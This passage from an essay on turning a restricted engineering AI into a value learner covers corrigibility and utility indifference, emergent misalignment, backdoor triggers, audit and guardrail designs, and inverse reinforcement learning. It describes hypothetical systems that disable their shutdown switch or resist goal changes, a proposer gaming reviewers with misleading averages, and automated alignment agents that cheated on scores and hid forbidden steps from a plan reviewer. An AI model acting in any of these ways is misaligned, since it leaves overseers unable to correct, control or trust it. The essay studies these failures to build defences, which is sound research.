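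For an upgrade, Uₙ would be the alloy score and Uₛ the new goal concerning people. Suppose the system expects 100 if developers leave it alone and 20 if they change it. Without the compensating term, it would give up as much as 80 to prevent the change. With the term, f = 100 − 20 = 80, so the changed case is worth 20 + 80 = 100, the same as the unchanged one. The system then expects 100 however likely a change is. Without the term, a 90% chance of being changed would reduce that to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28.

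The compensation of 80 exists only in the system's scoring, so nobody has to give the system anything. The compensation also leaves the new goal intact, because it is already fixed when the system chooses a₂, and adding the same number to every option does not change which is best.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applied the same device directly to a change of values. When a system moves from goal u to goal v, its score becomes v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C, where u→v means the change goes through, u→u means it fails, and C is a constant left over from earlier changes. Armstrong proved that such a system fully pursues u until the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change.

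The compensation has to be accurate. If developers had fixed it at 90, the system would gain 10 from being changed and so have a reason to cause the change. Soares and colleagues warn that a system with too much to gain from its own shutdown might deliberately do harm to get someone to press the button. A fixed number would also become wrong whenever the system's prospects changed, which is why f depends on what the system does.

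### Where the compensation fails

An indifferent system has no reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the alloy system writes new software for its furnaces, and making them respond to the switch would lower its expected alloy score from 100 to 99. If it does so, it expects 99 without a goal change. With a change, the new goal scores 20 and the compensation is 79, so the total is also 99. If it leaves out the switch, it expects 100 without a change. With a change, the furnaces won't respond and the new goal might score 0, but the compensation would then rise to 100, so the total is also 100. The system therefore leaves out the switch to gain 1 point. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do this however small the gain and however great the damage to the new goal.

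Arbital's *Utility indifference* attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of the second goal. Anything that harms that goal raises the compensation by the same amount, so the system acts as if the goal did not exist until the switch operates. Armstrong accepted that an indifferent system might dismantle its own button for raw materials, and said that developers would have to combine indifference with more active measures. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds that the compensating term does not cancel any separate reason the normal goal may give the system to press or disable the button. As one safeguard, it suggests building the button so that tampering uses up substantial resources, which the system would rather use for its ordinary work.

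A stranger failure arises because the system judges its first action as though the button will not be pressed. In an example by Soares and colleagues, a system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the system only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the system calculates an expected score of 10. The coin is still fair, but the system will be switched off whenever the coin lands tails. An alloy system with the same flaw might ensure that its developers replace its goal after every failed batch.

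Armstrong's version has a further drawback, which he described as a necessary feature of indifference. The system will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain by its present standard. Even the day before an upgrade that adds human welfare to its goals, it would sacrifice any amount of welfare for a slightly stronger alloy. Indifference only keeps the system from resisting the change, so other safeguards would have to constrain it until the change is complete.

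The formulas are also hard to apply in practice because they assume that developers can read and edit the system's utility function, and a trained neural network has no line of code that contains its goal. Developers would have to train the network to behave as though it had the compensated function, then find out whether it had learned that function or something that only looks similar.

### Goals that accept updates

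Hudson tries a different construction, in which the system can refuse updates to its goal without sacrificing anything, so it has nothing to gain from preventing them in ways that require a sacrifice. Its reward for an action is the score it predicts it would get under the original goal if it took that action *and refused all updates*, plus a small bonus, δ, if it in fact accepts them. It does not consider any later rewards.

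Suppose a robot has to cross a room to reach a target. A tile on the direct route may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off to one side disables such requests. Going directly and refusing requests is worth 100, and the detour to the button lowers this to 95. With a bonus of 1 for accepting requests, the direct route is worth 101 if the robot accepts them and 100 if it refuses, while the detour is worth at most 96. The robot does best by going straight to the target and stopping if asked. Under the original goal, going directly and accepting requests was the worst of the four choices, because the robot might be shut down before it reached the target.

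Hudson reports that the method produced corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds. In language models, instructions based on the same idea sharply reduced how often the models disguised their written reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down. The proof does not cover goals that include their own preservation as an end in itself. It also does not cover cases where the system can disable updates without penalty, so developers must make sure that tampering carries at least a small penalty. The method needs an extension to prevent the system from building uncorrectable successors.

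The proof also describes systems that choose the best action for their reward, but a trained system may learn a goal that differs from its reward. Researchers have not settled whether training makes systems accept correction or resist it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem, but it also reports a more hopeful argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that if training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, it may favour systems that correct their own lapses and so stay corrigible. This would require a lot of practice at being corrected, and a restricted system may have had little.

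### Whether a restricted system would resist

All these arguments concern agents that can think about being changed. Soares and colleagues say it is easy to make a simple program shut down at the press of a button. This becomes hard when a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating its programmers or building another agent without a button. A system that invents alloys but has no model of itself or its operators may never consider any of these.

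The existing system may also have nothing to protect. Suppose its only goal is to complete one commission, which it finishes on Monday, and its developers change its goals on Tuesday. It expects the full 100 whether or not they change it, so the difference that Armstrong wanted to cancel is already zero. A change during the commission would restore the difference, so developers should wait until the system is idle. They would also need to know that its goals are bounded. A system that has worked through thousands of commissions in training may have learned to care about the total, and would then have a stake in every future one.

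A system can learn to avoid interruptions without understanding them, so its ignorance protects less than it first appears to. Arbital describes work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on simple programs that learn from rewards. One type, a Q-learner, values each situation by the best next step available from it. It does this even if an operator interrupts it there, so it does not learn to stay away. A SARSA learner uses the rewards it actually receives. It may start to avoid places that tend to precede low rewards, although it has no concept of an operator or a switch. Orseau and Armstrong found that a small change to the algorithm prevents this. Developers who often interrupt a restricted system during training should check for the same effect.

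A system without human models can still have a model of itself. An engineering system might know a good deal about computers, including the one it runs on. Suppose it learns that stray radiation sometimes corrupts stored numbers, that corrupted numbers produce worse alloys, and that a backup can restore them. If it has been restoring its own parameters every night, it will also undo its developers' first attempt to edit its goals, even if it doesn't know that anyone made the edit. Yudkowsky's behaviourist genie would be better protected against this, since its designers limit its model of itself as well as of people.

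If the system does have long-range goals, the upgrade may teach it that people might replace them. A system that reads about engineers will learn that people alter machines that don't work as intended, and if it reads about AI, it may find the plan for its own upgrade. The period after it learns this and before its goals are replaced is therefore dangerous.

So developers have a strong reason to make the system accept updates before they teach it about people. Hudson's definition of corrigibility makes this at least conceivable, because it refers to updates that arrive through designated channels. A channel can be defined technically, for example by a particular cryptographic signature on a file, which a system can recognise without knowing anything about who wrote the file. But the system would then accept updates just as readily from a thief who had stolen the key. *Revisiting the shutdown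 problem* (2026) requires only that systems comply in specified circumstances, but if those circumstances include who is asking and why, a restricted system could not recognise them.

Other parts of corrigibility also have to wait until the system has human models. Developers can't train a system not to manipulate its programmers while it has no concept of a programmer. Before the transition, they could install and test its willingness to accept a signed file and maintain the channel, but they could train it to be honest with the people who send the file only after it knew enough to deceive them.

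### Pointing the new goal at people

Even a system that accepts its new goal may attach it to the wrong thing. In a 2011 paper, Peter de Blanc described a related problem called an ontological crisis. A system's ontology is the set of things in its model of the world. Designers define a goal in terms of one model, and when the system adopts a better model, the things the goal refers to may no longer be in it. For example, chemists once thought that heat was a fluid. If a machine of that period had the goal of filling a tank with heat fluid, it would be unclear what the machine should do when it learns that heat is the motion of molecules.

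De Blanc suggested translating the goal from the old model to the new one. For simple models with a finite number of states, he looked for the correspondence between old and new states that best preserves how actions lead from one state to the next, and used it to transfer the scores. This will probably work for the heat machine, because molecular motion behaves in many ways as the fluid was supposed to. It would not help an upgrade much, because although the system can carry its concept of alloy strength into an enlarged model of the world, nothing in its old model corresponds to what an engineer wants. Developers have to find that new concept in the upgraded system and attach the goal to it.

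Finding it is hard because, as Petersen notes, inspecting a machine's computational state is typically not enough to establish what its values are about. Petersen also raises a difficulty that may be worse for systems that learn about people late. No system can keep track of every detail of the world, so it has to group details into abstractions that are useful for its goals. An alloy system that studies people while it still works for an alloy score might sort them into those who approve designs, those who delay them and those who supply nickel. These categories could be accurate, but if developers then attach the new goal to the category of people who approve designs, they may have told the system to collect approvals, a proxy that came from the system's concepts and that nobody chose as the goal.

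Developers might not need to find the concept if they give the system an indirect goal at the start. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to realise the values described in a letter inside a sealed envelope. Learning the contents would change the agent's beliefs but not its goal, so it has no replacement to resist. Before it learns them, the agent behaves well because it can guess that the letter probably concerns human welfare, and it avoids doing anything irreversible to people. A system without human models could represent an envelope, but it would have no basis for that guess. The goal must also refer to the letter as it was when its author sealed it, or the agent could satisfy the goal by substituting an easier letter.

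The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom exaggerated the whole difficulty. In a review that *Superintelligence 20* quotes, Davis argued that a machine able to manipulate people would need a good understanding of what they consider moral, and that if it can understand human morality, it is hard to see the technical obstacle to making it comply. He proposed telling the AI to do nothing that most of a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI can't influence their opinions.

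Today's language models are some evidence for Davis's proposal, since they can usually understand an instruction like this and often follow it. But they learned human concepts early, and developers then trained them to follow instructions phrased in those concepts. Davis's proposal assumes this training, which an upgraded alloy system would not yet have had.

### When a narrow change spreads

Developers would probably change a network's goals by training it on examples of the behaviour they want. Experiments on language models show that such training can alter much more than the examples cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. When the team then asked the model eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming,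 about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The version that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

The flawed code alone does not explain this result. In a comparison run, the training examples contained equally insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, and that model did not become broadly misaligned. A plausible explanation is that the undisclosed flaws pushed GPT-4o towards the character of someone who would harm a trusting user, and that it then acted as that character in other contexts. If so, the effect depends on the model having learned many human characters from text. A restricted system would not have learned them before the transition, so the same training might only make it write bad code.

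After developers add human models, the system may start to generalize broadly from narrow training examples, just as they begin to train its new goals. A consistent fault in those examples, such as rewarding answers that reassure an engineer when the tests were inconclusive, could then affect how the system treats people in general. This generalization could also be useful if a modest number of good examples improved conduct far beyond the situations they describe. Nobody has tested either possibility on a system that learned about people late.

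Betley and co-authors also showed how tests could miss the damage. They trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but otherwise seemed normal. Developers would therefore need to test an upgraded copy on much more than the tasks they trained it on, and under widely varied conditions, even if the copy is not trying to hide anything. They would also need to retest it after any later training, since trained models can revert to earlier behaviour.

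## Building new value-learning systems beside the restricted ones

Developers keep the alloy system working on alloys, with its goal unchanged, and train a separate system on data about people, starting with one too small to do much harm. The new system's goal can concern people from the start, so it has no older goal to defend. Overseers can also still treat any sign that the alloy system is modelling people as a cause for alarm.

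Yudkowsky's two-stage plan already included a second AI, to be built in the time gained by using the first. Building a new value-learning system beside a restricted one requires more of the restricted system, which is supposed to help build and check the new one even though it has no model of the human values the new one must learn.

### Help that needs no knowledge of people

*Thoughts on Human Models* gives theorem proving as an example of a hard task that developers can specify without mentioning people. Developers could use it immediately to check a program that is supposed to keep the new system off every network. A restricted system could search for a mathematical proof that no input makes the program open a connection. Developers wouldn't have to trust the system that found the proof, because a much simpler program can check the steps.

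A restricted system could also design chips that stop one program from reading another's memory. Chips are harder to check than proofs because the manufactured chip may differ from the design. Cheaper computing power would also let developers train many versions of the value learner and see which results were due to chance.

Some safety research already does not use human models. Kumar and Garrabrant list methods for interrupting an agent safely, measuring its side effects and containing it. They suggest that some results from approaches based on human feedback would still hold if an independent algorithm supplied the feedback. A restricted system could develop all of this work further before anyone trains a value learner.

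Building tools to analyze the value learner requires more care. If developers asked a restricted system to explain the value learner's weights, it would learn about people in the process, because those weights contain a human model. Developers could instead have it write analysis software for networks trained on physics, then run the software on the value learner themselves. They would also have to be careful with feedback, because if they kept telling the restricted system which findings had reassured them, it would learn what reassures them.

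None of this help includes a judgement about people. A proof needs an exact statement of what it proves. We can write one for "this program never opens a network connection", but nobody knows how to write one for "this answer does not mislead its reader", because the same sentence may inform an engineer and mislead a patient.

A restricted system also can't check whether the value learner has learned a value correctly. Suppose an elderly man doesn't want to move to a care home but tells his children he does, to spare them worry. The value learner records a wish to move. A restricted system could confirm that this record follows from his words under the rules the developers chose, but it would have no way to detect that he didn't mean them.

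Scanning and simulating a human brain requires knowledge of both physical science and people. Arbital's list of open problems for a task-directed AI includes how to specify this job so that the simulation is accurate enough not to be "crazy or psychotic". A restricted system could work on the scanner and the chemistry of nerve cells, but somebody who understands people would have to decide whether the simulated person was sane and still the same person.

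### Running the tree of people directly

Garrabrant's 2021 illustration, the tree of copies of a person who consult further copies, depends on brain scanning. The arrangement is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". If the question is how to cure a disease, one copy might look for a suitable protein while another, much further down the tree, solves a small chemistry problem.

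Developers can approximate the tree by training, using iterated distillation and amplification. They train a model to imitate a person who has help from an earlier version of the model, then repeat the process with the improved model as the helper. Each round can introduce errors, which a literal tree of simulated people would avoid. For concreteness, Garrabrant imagined running the literal tree by turning Jupiter into a supercomputer and inventing the scanner, and called this a silly plan.

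He also described a way to keep the tree finite. Each question comes with a budget. A copy with a budget of 8 might ask another copy a smaller question with a budget of 4, and a copy with no budget left must answer alone. Without this limit, each copy's answer could depend on other copies' answers forever, and the tree might have no well-defined output.

Collman doubted that the people in the tree would do what they were asked. If someone asked the tree a trivial question, such as whether its members like bananas, a person with almost unlimited help could answer it or could use the reply to explain how to save lives. Collman thought a person who cared about the world would explain how to save lives, and that with enough reflection nearly everyone would reason this way. Garrabrant replied that he wouldn't build the tree out of such a person. Shah agreed that it should contain people who try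 to do what the user wants.

Another participant, Donald Hobson, offered a partial answer. He argued that someone near the bottom of the tree who receives a chemistry problem helps the world most by solving it, because copies elsewhere are already working on everything else. Collman found this plausible, but he couldn't see how the copies would reliably reach that conclusion.

Hobson expected a small tree to preserve human values roughly, and a large one to fill up with extremely catchy ideas that nobody really wanted. Steiner was pessimistic for a similar reason. If a process runs repeatedly on its own output, the outputs that survive may be the ones best at reproducing themselves. Hobson also asked why anyone with this technology would bother with a tree when they could run copies of safety researchers in a virtual village and get a hundred years of their work in five minutes.

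A restricted system could not settle any of the participants' doubts, which are about how people behave under strange conditions. The tree's computers would also certainly be running minds that may be able to suffer, which Kumar and Garrabrant had listed only as a possible harm of human models.

### Checking a transit plan

In Kumar and Garrabrant's city transit example, a single system designs the network. Two systems could instead share the work. A new value-learning system that knows about the residents would propose the network, and the restricted system would then check the loads and travel times.

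Suppose the plan sends a train over an old bridge every two minutes. The restricted system calculates that the bridge can safely carry only one every three minutes. It also finds that a journey listed as 12 minutes would take 15, because the trains can't brake as late as the timetable requires. An attractive map or a moving story about commuters would not affect either result. The new system's knowledge of how to impress people would not help it get a false load figure past the restricted system, which is the independence Kumar and Garrabrant wanted from an audit.

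The restricted system would miss other errors. The number of people who use a line depends partly on whether they feel safe walking to the station at night. The restricted system can't estimate that, so it has to take the passenger forecast from the system it is checking. If the forecast is 5,000 passengers in the busiest hour and the trains hold 6,000, the line passes the check. If 8,000 people turn up on the first day, the trains can't hold them all, even though the restricted system's calculations were correct.

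A plan can also mislead when all its numbers are correct. Suppose 100,000 people each travel for 40 minutes. One plan cuts this to 32 minutes for 90,000 of them and raises it to 70 for the other 10,000, who work night shifts at the edge of the city. The average is 35.8 minutes. A second plan gives everyone a 37-minute journey. If the new system has learned that its reviewers compare averages, it may recommend the first plan and present the average first. The restricted system would confirm the average. It could also list the times for every district, but somebody would have to ask for the list and notice the 70-minute journeys.

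Developers could require such a list for every plan. They could add rules as they discovered more tricks, but each rule would cover only an error someone had already thought of.

Developers should also avoid training the new system to pass the restricted system's checks. Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about designs that fool human reviewers applies to an automated one too. A learner rewarded whenever the bridge calculation comes out right may find a gap in the calculation. Even if developers run the checks only after training, repeated rejections create some of the same pressure, as they do with human reviewers.

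*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposes about half a dozen largely independent ways of detecting misalignment. If one of them gives a warning, developers look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. With excellent and varied tests, they might be able to do this thousands of times without making the tests unreliable. With only two or three tests, even a handful of attempts could produce a model that evades them. These are rough estimates based on judgement, but they suggest using a restricted system as one more test, provided it makes different mistakes from the others.

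The essay limits its proposal to systems of about human expert level, because much more capable ones might get around the tests in ways no human tester would have tried. A restricted system might still detect a technical trick by such a system, but it would miss a psychological one.

### A checker that does model people

Some researchers are designing a separate system that could check for psychological tricks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the Scientist AI proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The Scientist AI's central part, the Predictor, produces its probability estimates. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain the underlying idea by dividing agency into intelligence, the pursuit of goals, and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

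The design starts with software that would convert claims in the training data, such as "the bridge is safe", into records that a certain person wrote them on a certain date. The statement that the bridge is safe is then treated as separate and unknown, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. It should therefore learn to explain why people make claims, including false ones, without learning to make such claims itself.

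Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone reads it. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, the Montreal organisation building the system, contrasts this with today's assistants, which developers train to please.

To use the Predictor as a guardrail, ordinary code would query it for the probability that a proposed action causes a specified harm, and the probability of that harm if the system does nothing. The code would then compare the two using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a transit plan has a 1% chance of causing the harm and doing nothing has a 0.1% chance, the log-odds differ by about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block the plan. The harm could be one that a restricted system couldn't represent, such as the council approving a network without realising what it does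 to night-shift workers.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor with dangerous hidden goals:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective, and define R as the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The real values are unknown. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many wrong safety judgements that all fit together. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing such harm.

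So the inequality helps only as far as those two arguments hold. It also doesn't cover misuse by people, mistakes caused by missing data, or agents that developers build around the Predictor. The whole design depends on converting ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but the paper lists only the requirements for this conversion, without a finished algorithm. LawZero itself describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

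Checking the Predictor's answers against known facts would not prove it honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, so a system can give a true answer that it doesn't believe, or an honest one that is wrong. A restricted system could check thousands of a Predictor's statements about bridges and alloys and find them all true. That would be somewhat reassuring, but it wouldn't show whether the Predictor reports its real estimate when asked about people. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves this problem.

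The Predictor isn't a complete value learner either. It would treat "torture is wrong" as something a person said, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise that it will arrive at moral truth. People still have to decide which harms to ask about. The system is still under development. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the system's core components at scale. According to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

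### Machines that work on alignment

In a new build, the older systems would help train the new one as well as check it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well current AI does this kind of work. They used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other language models. They chose ten failures, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

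Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, choose a method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the outcome. For each test, the score was

(new result − original result) / (1 − original result)

where 1 is a perfect result. A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which drops to zero if any one test shows no improvement. They could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers threw out methods that significantly damaged general ability.

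For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvement held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

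The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test and revise it, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150. A fairer conclusion is that agents can try many more ideas than people. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their performance.

A smaller trial comes closer to building a new system. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. So a somewhat weaker system can help align a stronger one, at least on faults that an audit already measures.

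The researchers confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. A few agents had tried to hide a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their plans. None of the 39 were included in the reported methods, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

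Honest agents could fail too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, and developers could wrongly believe they had succeeded. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by choosing failures for which tests already existed, and they caution that their results may not extend to research without such tests.

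A restricted system could do part of this work, such as adjusting a training program to raise a score without being told that the score measured deception. The rest would be much harder. Nearly all the methods against sycophancy trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and a system without a concept of flattery would struggle to devise that. The agents also relied on earlier research about such behaviour. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from one sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though a single run is weak evidence. Both Claude and the planned Predictor have human models, so neither project shows that a system without them could do the same work.

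### When the new system can use the old one

The two systems are hard to keep separate once they have to work together. Suppose the value learner can send orders to the alloy system. The value learner may be too small to design anything dangerous itself, but it could order the design from the alloy system, which has no model of what the design is for. Together, the two could do much of what a single upgraded system could do, and the alloy system's lack of human models would no longer protect people.

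Developers could put people between the new systems and the restricted ones to read every order. Those people would depend on explanations from a system that has a model of how they judge, and they would slow everything down. A commenter on Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI objected that human involvement in every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. To make such decisions well, people would need advice from other AI systems, which would also need human decisions. The owners would be under constant pressure to let the systems communicate directly.

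Testing each system separately would not show that the pair was safe. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. Those agents all had human models, so the finding applies only loosely to a pair in which one system has none. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether their safety argument holds when several Predictors interact.

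Keeping the value learner small would limit both its danger and its usefulness. If the restricted system proposes an engineered microbe that cleans polluted rivers, the value learner has to understand the microbe well enough to predict how it would affect people downstream. It therefore needs something close to the restricted system's technical ability, which would make it a powerful AI with human models, the same result as upgrading the restricted system. However, this AI would have learned about values while it was weak, before gaining its other abilities.

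That order is an advantage only if good behaviour lasts as the system grows. Chen and colleagues' results are encouraging for training methods, which they applied afresh to each larger model. They did not make one well-behaved model more capable, or test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers might well use to bring a value learner up to the level of the restricted systems. The model sizes are also modest. Going from 2 billion parameters to a trillion would take about four successive 4.7-fold increases.

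*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* gives a reason for optimism. Developers would train AI agents on research questions that people can grade, rewarding them for handling evidence well, and then move them on to questions that nobody can grade. If the agents were reasonably well aligned at the start, they could watch each other for drift and correct it. Developers could test part of this by withholding several years of research from the agents and seeing whether they rediscover it.

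A critic in the comments replied that agents trained not to look misaligned will look aligned whether or not they are. Agents could also behave in many ways between honest work and deliberate scheming. For example, their goals might shift with their surroundings, and a group of such agents might drift together. Another objection was that agents may be able to tell which questions people can grade, and behave differently on the rest. The essay concedes that an agent whose real aim is human approval would appear to seek the truth until doing so no longer won approval.

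The questions put to a value learner would change in the same way. At first, developers might ask it whether a resident prefers 19 degrees or 21, and the resident could tell them if it is right. Later they might ask which transit network will serve the city best for fifty years. A restricted system could help them grade the engineering in that answer, but it would not make the judgement about what residents will care about any easier to grade.

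Developers could use each value learner to supervise the next, slightly larger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents worked on a version of this problem, training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The company says the agents outperformed human researchers, so progress on the method could be fast. But if the first learner had mistaken the elderly man's politeness for a wish to move, it would mark its successor wrong for recognizing that he was only being polite.

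## Whether a more capable system learns human values better

Whether developers upgrade the existing system or build a new one, a capable learner receives data about people and works out what they want. People who plan to wait hope that a stronger learner will do this better, as an experienced chemist picks up a new branch of chemistry faster than a student. The comparison holds for only part of the job, because a learner of values often has only people's behaviour and opinions to go on, without the kind of experiments that show chemists when an answer is wrong.

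### Working back from behaviour

Most methods describe what a person wants with a reward function, R, a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. The learner can't observe R. It can observe the person's behaviour, b, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each candidate for R is:

P(R | b) = P(b | R) × P(R) / P(b)

P(R) is the probability the learner gave that candidate before it saw the behaviour. P(b | R) is the probability of the behaviour if the candidate is correct. P(b) is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1.

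To calculate P(b | R), the learner has to assume something about how people turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a common assumption, that people are noisily rational. They choose better options more often, but not always:

P(a | R) = exp(R(a)/t) / Σₓ exp(R(x)/t)

Here a is the option the person chose, R(a) is its reward, and exp is the exponential function. Σₓ adds up the same expression for every available option x. The number t sets how noisy the choice is. When t is close to zero, the person almost always picks the best option, and when t is very large, the choice is nearly random.

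Suppose a thermostat has two candidate models of a resident's values. The first assigns 1 to 21 degrees and 0 to 19 degrees, and the second reverses these values. The thermostat starts at 50% for each and sets t, the assumed noise in the resident's choices, to 1. If the resident chooses 21 degrees one evening, the probability of the first candidate rises to 73%, and after three such evenings it reaches 95%. With t at 2, which assumes more noise, the same three evenings would raise it only to 82%. The conclusion therefore depends on both the data and how error-prone the learner assumes people are.

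Now suppose the resident wrongly believes that a higher setting warms the room faster. He wants 21 degrees, turns the dial to 25 every evening and falls asleep. The formula treats mistakes as random, but this one is the same every time. If the thermostat compares "wants 25" with "wants 21" on the same scale as before, ten evenings give odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, and more data makes the thermostat more confident in it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier research that found the same weakness, which arises because people depart from rationality in systematic ways.

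### What a stronger learner adds

A more capable learner could consider a third explanation, that the resident wants 21 degrees but misunderstands the dial. A restricted system would already have the engineering knowledge that the setting doesn't change how fast the room warms, but it would need a human model to account for people's false beliefs about their own machines.

A stronger learner may also need fewer examples. If it already represents the difference between wanting something and agreeing to it out of politeness, it could learn as much from one hesitant reply as a weaker learner does from hundreds of choices. It can also recognise when it is unsure. Suppose a planning system thinks there is a 90% chance that residents would welcome a tram line through a park, a gain of 10, and a 10% chance that they would hate losing the park, a loss of 200. Building the line without asking has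 an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. If asking costs 1 and the system then builds only with the residents' agreement, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. A system that was certain of the residents' approval would see no reason to ask.

*Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* gives the most optimistic version of this argument. It points out that a system able to do scientific research must hold several competing hypotheses, update them on evidence and find cheap, safe experiments to choose between them. The system must also notice when a model is being used outside the conditions in which it has been tested. A value learner with these abilities could apply them to its theories about people. It would have a reason to do so, because it aims at outcomes that people prefer, and knowing their preferences better helps it reach those outcomes,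 just as knowing more about metals helps a system that designs alloys. The essay even suggests that surveys of what people want could become the bottleneck in AI progress.

This would support using a restricted phase, which is supposed to produce excellent scientists. But the argument applies only to systems that are already value learners. The essay predicts disaster for a capable system with a fixed goal written by people, and an alloy system with a fixed alloy score is such a system until its developers change its goal. The argument therefore applies better to a new system than to an upgraded one. The essay's author also did not know how to get all the required caution from a neural network trained with existing methods, and proposed combining networks with explicit statistics and symbolic reasoning.

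### Behaviour that fits opposite wants

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what the best possible observer could infer about a person's values. They assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. They call this complete pattern of behaviour a policy and split it into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents everything that turns those wants into actions, including mistakes and biases. The observer has to find the correct pair.

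Even a more capable system can't learn a person's values from behaviour alone. Suppose a woman values the tram at 3 and the bus at 1, and her planner picks the option with the highest value, so she takes the tram. Now suppose instead that she values the tram at −3 and the bus at −1, and her planner picks the option with the *lowest* value. She still takes the tram. The same is true of every other choice she could face, because reversing the sign of every value turns the highest into the lowest. Her behaviour therefore fits both a competent person who likes trams and a person who hates them but always picks the option she values least. A system that accepted the second description and tried to help her would put her on the bus.

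In the terms of Bayes' rule, the learner has to average over every planner the person might have:

P(b | R) = Σₚ P(b | R, p) × P(p)

P(p) is the probability that people have planner p, and without it the sum has no definite value. The noisily rational formula avoids this problem by assuming a single planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the absurd second description of the woman. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Adding two minus signs makes a program hardly any longer, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one. Other wrong descriptions are even simpler, such as that she wants nothing and merely has habits, or that she wants exactly what she does and never errs. A sensible description is longer than either of these because it has to list her biases separately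 from her wants, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

They also show that an observer who picks a matching pair and acts on it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. A cautious system might look for a plan that scores well under every surviving candidate, but no plan can score well under both R and −R.

The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because it depends on which programming languages count as reasonable. People can also work out roughly what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people rely on "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what counts as a mistake and can't be derived from observation alone. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. One such assumption might be that someone who touches a hot pan and screams did not want to be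 burned.

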